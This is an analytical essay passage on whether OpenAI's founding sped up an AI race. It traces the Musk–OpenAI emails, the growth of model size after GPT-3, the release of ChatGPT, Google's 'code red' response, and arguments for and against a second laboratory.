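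The founders then considered selling a cryptocurrency to the public. In January 2018 Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team were worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support the sale because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

On 31 January Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk a count of the papers submitted to a leading neural network conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top American universities 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the count to OpenAI's leaders 42 minutes later. It was weak evidence for the claims he made to them, that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant.

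Karpathy gave a better argument that night. The main algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, he wrote, so progress came mostly from computing power, data and engineering. Google could copy any idea OpenAI published and immediately use it on a larger scale, he argued, but OpenAI could not do the same with Google's ideas. He thought a for-profit OpenAI would attract investors but might never catch up, and that Tesla's car sales were the only realistic source of enough money. At 3:52 a.m., Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that Karpathy was "exactly right".

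Brockman had already replied that OpenAI should expand instead. He believed OpenAI was on course to solve the safety problem, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. On that view, letting Google win would have seemed dangerous, and taking money from investors would have seemed responsible. People in a race often reason like this, which is one reason races are hard to stop.

By March Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with profits capped at 50 times what they put in. Zilis told Musk that the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", meaning to be close to the technology. In April she reported that OpenAI's program for playing *Dota 2* was improving so fast that some staff feared AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

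On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI was meant to be a counterweight to Google, but it had been renting Google's computers. Nine days later Musk said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to Google was "0%. Not 1%". He wanted OpenAI to spend billions of dollars a year, starting immediately. He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX.

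OpenAI met the condition Musk had stated. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. In the draft announcement, OpenAI explained that it needed to grow "much faster than we'd planned" because spending on computing was rising quickly.

This is the best documented link in the chain. Private messages from the time show a fear of losing to Google, and OpenAI's leaders responded by raising money to go faster. There is much weaker evidence that they also cut back on safety at this stage, which is the other half of a race. The founding made the turn to investors possible but not inevitable. OpenAI could have stayed a small laboratory, or its researchers could have gone to Tesla, as Musk wanted.

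The same draft promised that OpenAI would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even for little or no payment, "to avoid a competitive race", so the founders knew a race was a danger. But the promise applied only if they agreed that the other organisation's values were good enough, and they had founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google.

### From GPT to ChatGPT

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in June 2017. OpenAI adopted it quickly and released its first GPT model (the T stands for "transformer") in 2018. When Altman wrote to Musk in December 2018, he hoped to have a program within a year that could write short stories and hold a good conversation.

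OpenAI's own contribution was its willingness to make such programs very large. GPT-3, which it described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Microsoft had published the largest comparable model, with 17 billion, only three months earlier. Over the following year and a half, Huawei, the South Korean company Naver, the Israeli start-up AI21, DeepMind, and Microsoft working with Nvidia all published models larger than GPT-3. The link between GPT-3 and these larger models is fairly strong. The companies could have reached that size without its example, but OpenAI had shown that the expense was worthwhile, which was probably the most valuable thing they learned from it.

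Anthropic's link to the founding looks direct, since Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start it in 2021. Musk told The Economist that they left because they did not trust Altman and that Anthropic would not otherwise exist. He dislikes Altman and was praising Amodei at the time, so he isn't a neutral witness. Amodei had worked at Google before OpenAI, and without OpenAI he might have stayed there. Google would then have been stronger and had one fewer competitor. But he might also have fallen out with Google and left to start a laboratory in some other year.

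When OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, at least two other companies had a similar product and had chosen to wait. Google had announced its chatbot LaMDA eighteen months earlier but had not made it generally available. Amodei has said that Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because he feared that releasing it would set off a race.

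We can usually only guess what would have happened without some event. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT, two competitors in nearly the same position were holding back, which suggests they would probably have waited longer if OpenAI had not released it. The release is therefore better evidence for the critics than the founding of OpenAI.

### How Google responded

The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". A month later it reported that Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from running the company, had returned for meetings about the response. According to the newspaper, a company presentation included plans to speed up fairness and ethics reviews of new AI products and to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept.

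Google moved faster and loosened its checks because of OpenAI, which comes close to strong evidence that OpenAI's founding started a race. But Google feared for its search business, not that OpenAI would build AGI first, as in the common account of the race. Commercial fear can still do the same damage to safety work.

Microsoft wanted to provoke Google, which owned DeepMind. Speaking about internet search in February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Google would have to respond and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance".

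In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of both. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 so that Hassabis and Page would not control AGI alone. Competition from OpenAI had now brought Page back to AI and led Google to give Hassabis many more researchers. Musk did get part of what he wanted, because Hassabis and Page now had a rival.

Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and started xAI the same year. When The Economist reminded him of the letter, he said he was one of many people who signed it. The link from OpenAI to xAI is only moderately strong. Musk's anger at OpenAI affected the timing, but he had wanted a major AI effort at Tesla since 2018 and would probably have built one somewhere.

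In July 2026, Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models within a month. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI. If OpenAI had not been founded, others would surely have taken some of these companies' places, but the field would very likely look different.

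### What if nobody had founded OpenAI?

The founding of OpenAI started the race only if DeepMind would otherwise have had no serious competitor, which seems unlikely. Facebook and Baidu had money and good researchers, the transformer was public, computing was getting cheaper, and Musk and Altman both wanted to do something about AI. Without OpenAI, the chance that nobody would have challenged Google by 2023 is perhaps one in ten.

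The race may have begun with worry about AI. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that people concerned about the risks helped bring about both DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up the field. Musk, for example, backed both partly out of fear. If Nielsen is right, OpenAI's founding was one step in a process that started before 2015.

It is harder to say how much time the founding gained or lost, and the critics rarely give a figure. Language model sizes allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and Microsoft's model had 17 billion a year later, about 11 times as many. If the largest models had continued to grow at that rate, one the size of GPT-3 would have appeared around the end of January 2021, about eight months after GPT-3 did.

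That figure is probably too low, because GPT-2 had encouraged others to build larger models, so growth would have been slower without OpenAI. Parameters are also a poor measure of ability. The gap may have been wider for public release, because Google had waited eighteen months with LaMDA and might have waited another year or two. OpenAI probably brought forward both very large language models and their public release by eight months to two years.

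The effect may have grown after 2022, when ChatGPT led investors to put far more money into the whole field. But the money might have come once anyone released a good chatbot, in which case OpenAI made the boom start earlier but not much bigger.

Losing a year of time for safety research would matter a good deal to anyone who thinks AGI could be catastrophic. But it would set safety research back by less than a full year, because researchers learn some things only by studying capable systems. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely may be glad to have had useful AI a year sooner.

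OpenAI's founding changed the character of the competition as well as its pace. Hassabis had hoped for a single team with no close rival, and he felt double-crossed by Musk and Hoffman. His plan was fragile anyway, because it required Google to keep a long lead over every company and government until AGI was built, which the founders expected to take years or decades.

In July 2026 Musk said that he had spoken to Hassabis for a few hours before Hassabis published a proposal for a regulator. Musk had suggested that the leading companies hold regular calls and test each other's models for a week or two before release. This was a modest version of the cooperation that Yudkowsky thought the launch had ruined, and it was still only a suggestion more than ten years after the launch.

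Goodwill among a few executives may not be enough to slow the race to AGI. In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a model that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. RAND concluded that incentives will keep favouring speed until governments and companies find ways to coordinate based on shared knowledge of the global risks. If that is right, the company that started the race could not end it by dropping out, since the others would still have reasons to hurry.

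### Was a second laboratory worth having?

The founders could defend their decision even if it brought AGI a year or two closer. They had some reason to distrust Google, given Page's views and an outside board that met only once. If Google had reached AGI alone, the public would have depended on a few people whom nobody else could check or replace.

Competition also made it easier for researchers to leave a laboratory they no longer trusted, as Amodei did, and continue similar work elsewhere. It also helped the public learn about the technology. Google kept its chatbot mostly to itself, while ChatGPT let hundreds of millions of people, including politicians, see what the technology could do while it was still fairly weak. That early warning had some value, though it is hard to say how much, since ChatGPT's release also made Google hurry.

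Some of these benefits did not require a race. In the example with two teams, halving enmity removes the danger without removing the second team. A laboratory with the same staff as OpenAI might have agreed with DeepMind to share safety methods, or to tell each other before a risky release. The released emails contain no sign that the founders proposed such an agreement to Hassabis in 2015. One critic argued that safety researchers who joined OpenAI could have worked at DeepMind instead. Many of them probably could have, though Page would then have been their ultimate boss.

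The harder problem for the founders' defence is that a nonprofit that spent tens of millions of dollars a year and published papers would have been too weak to restrain Google. To be a counterweight, OpenAI had to match Google's computing power. That took billions of dollars, and investors who supplied billions expected products. Musk recognised the need for billions in 2018, when he told his former colleagues to find "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2015 the founders had planned to be a counterweight to Google while promising recruits an organisation that did not need to make money.
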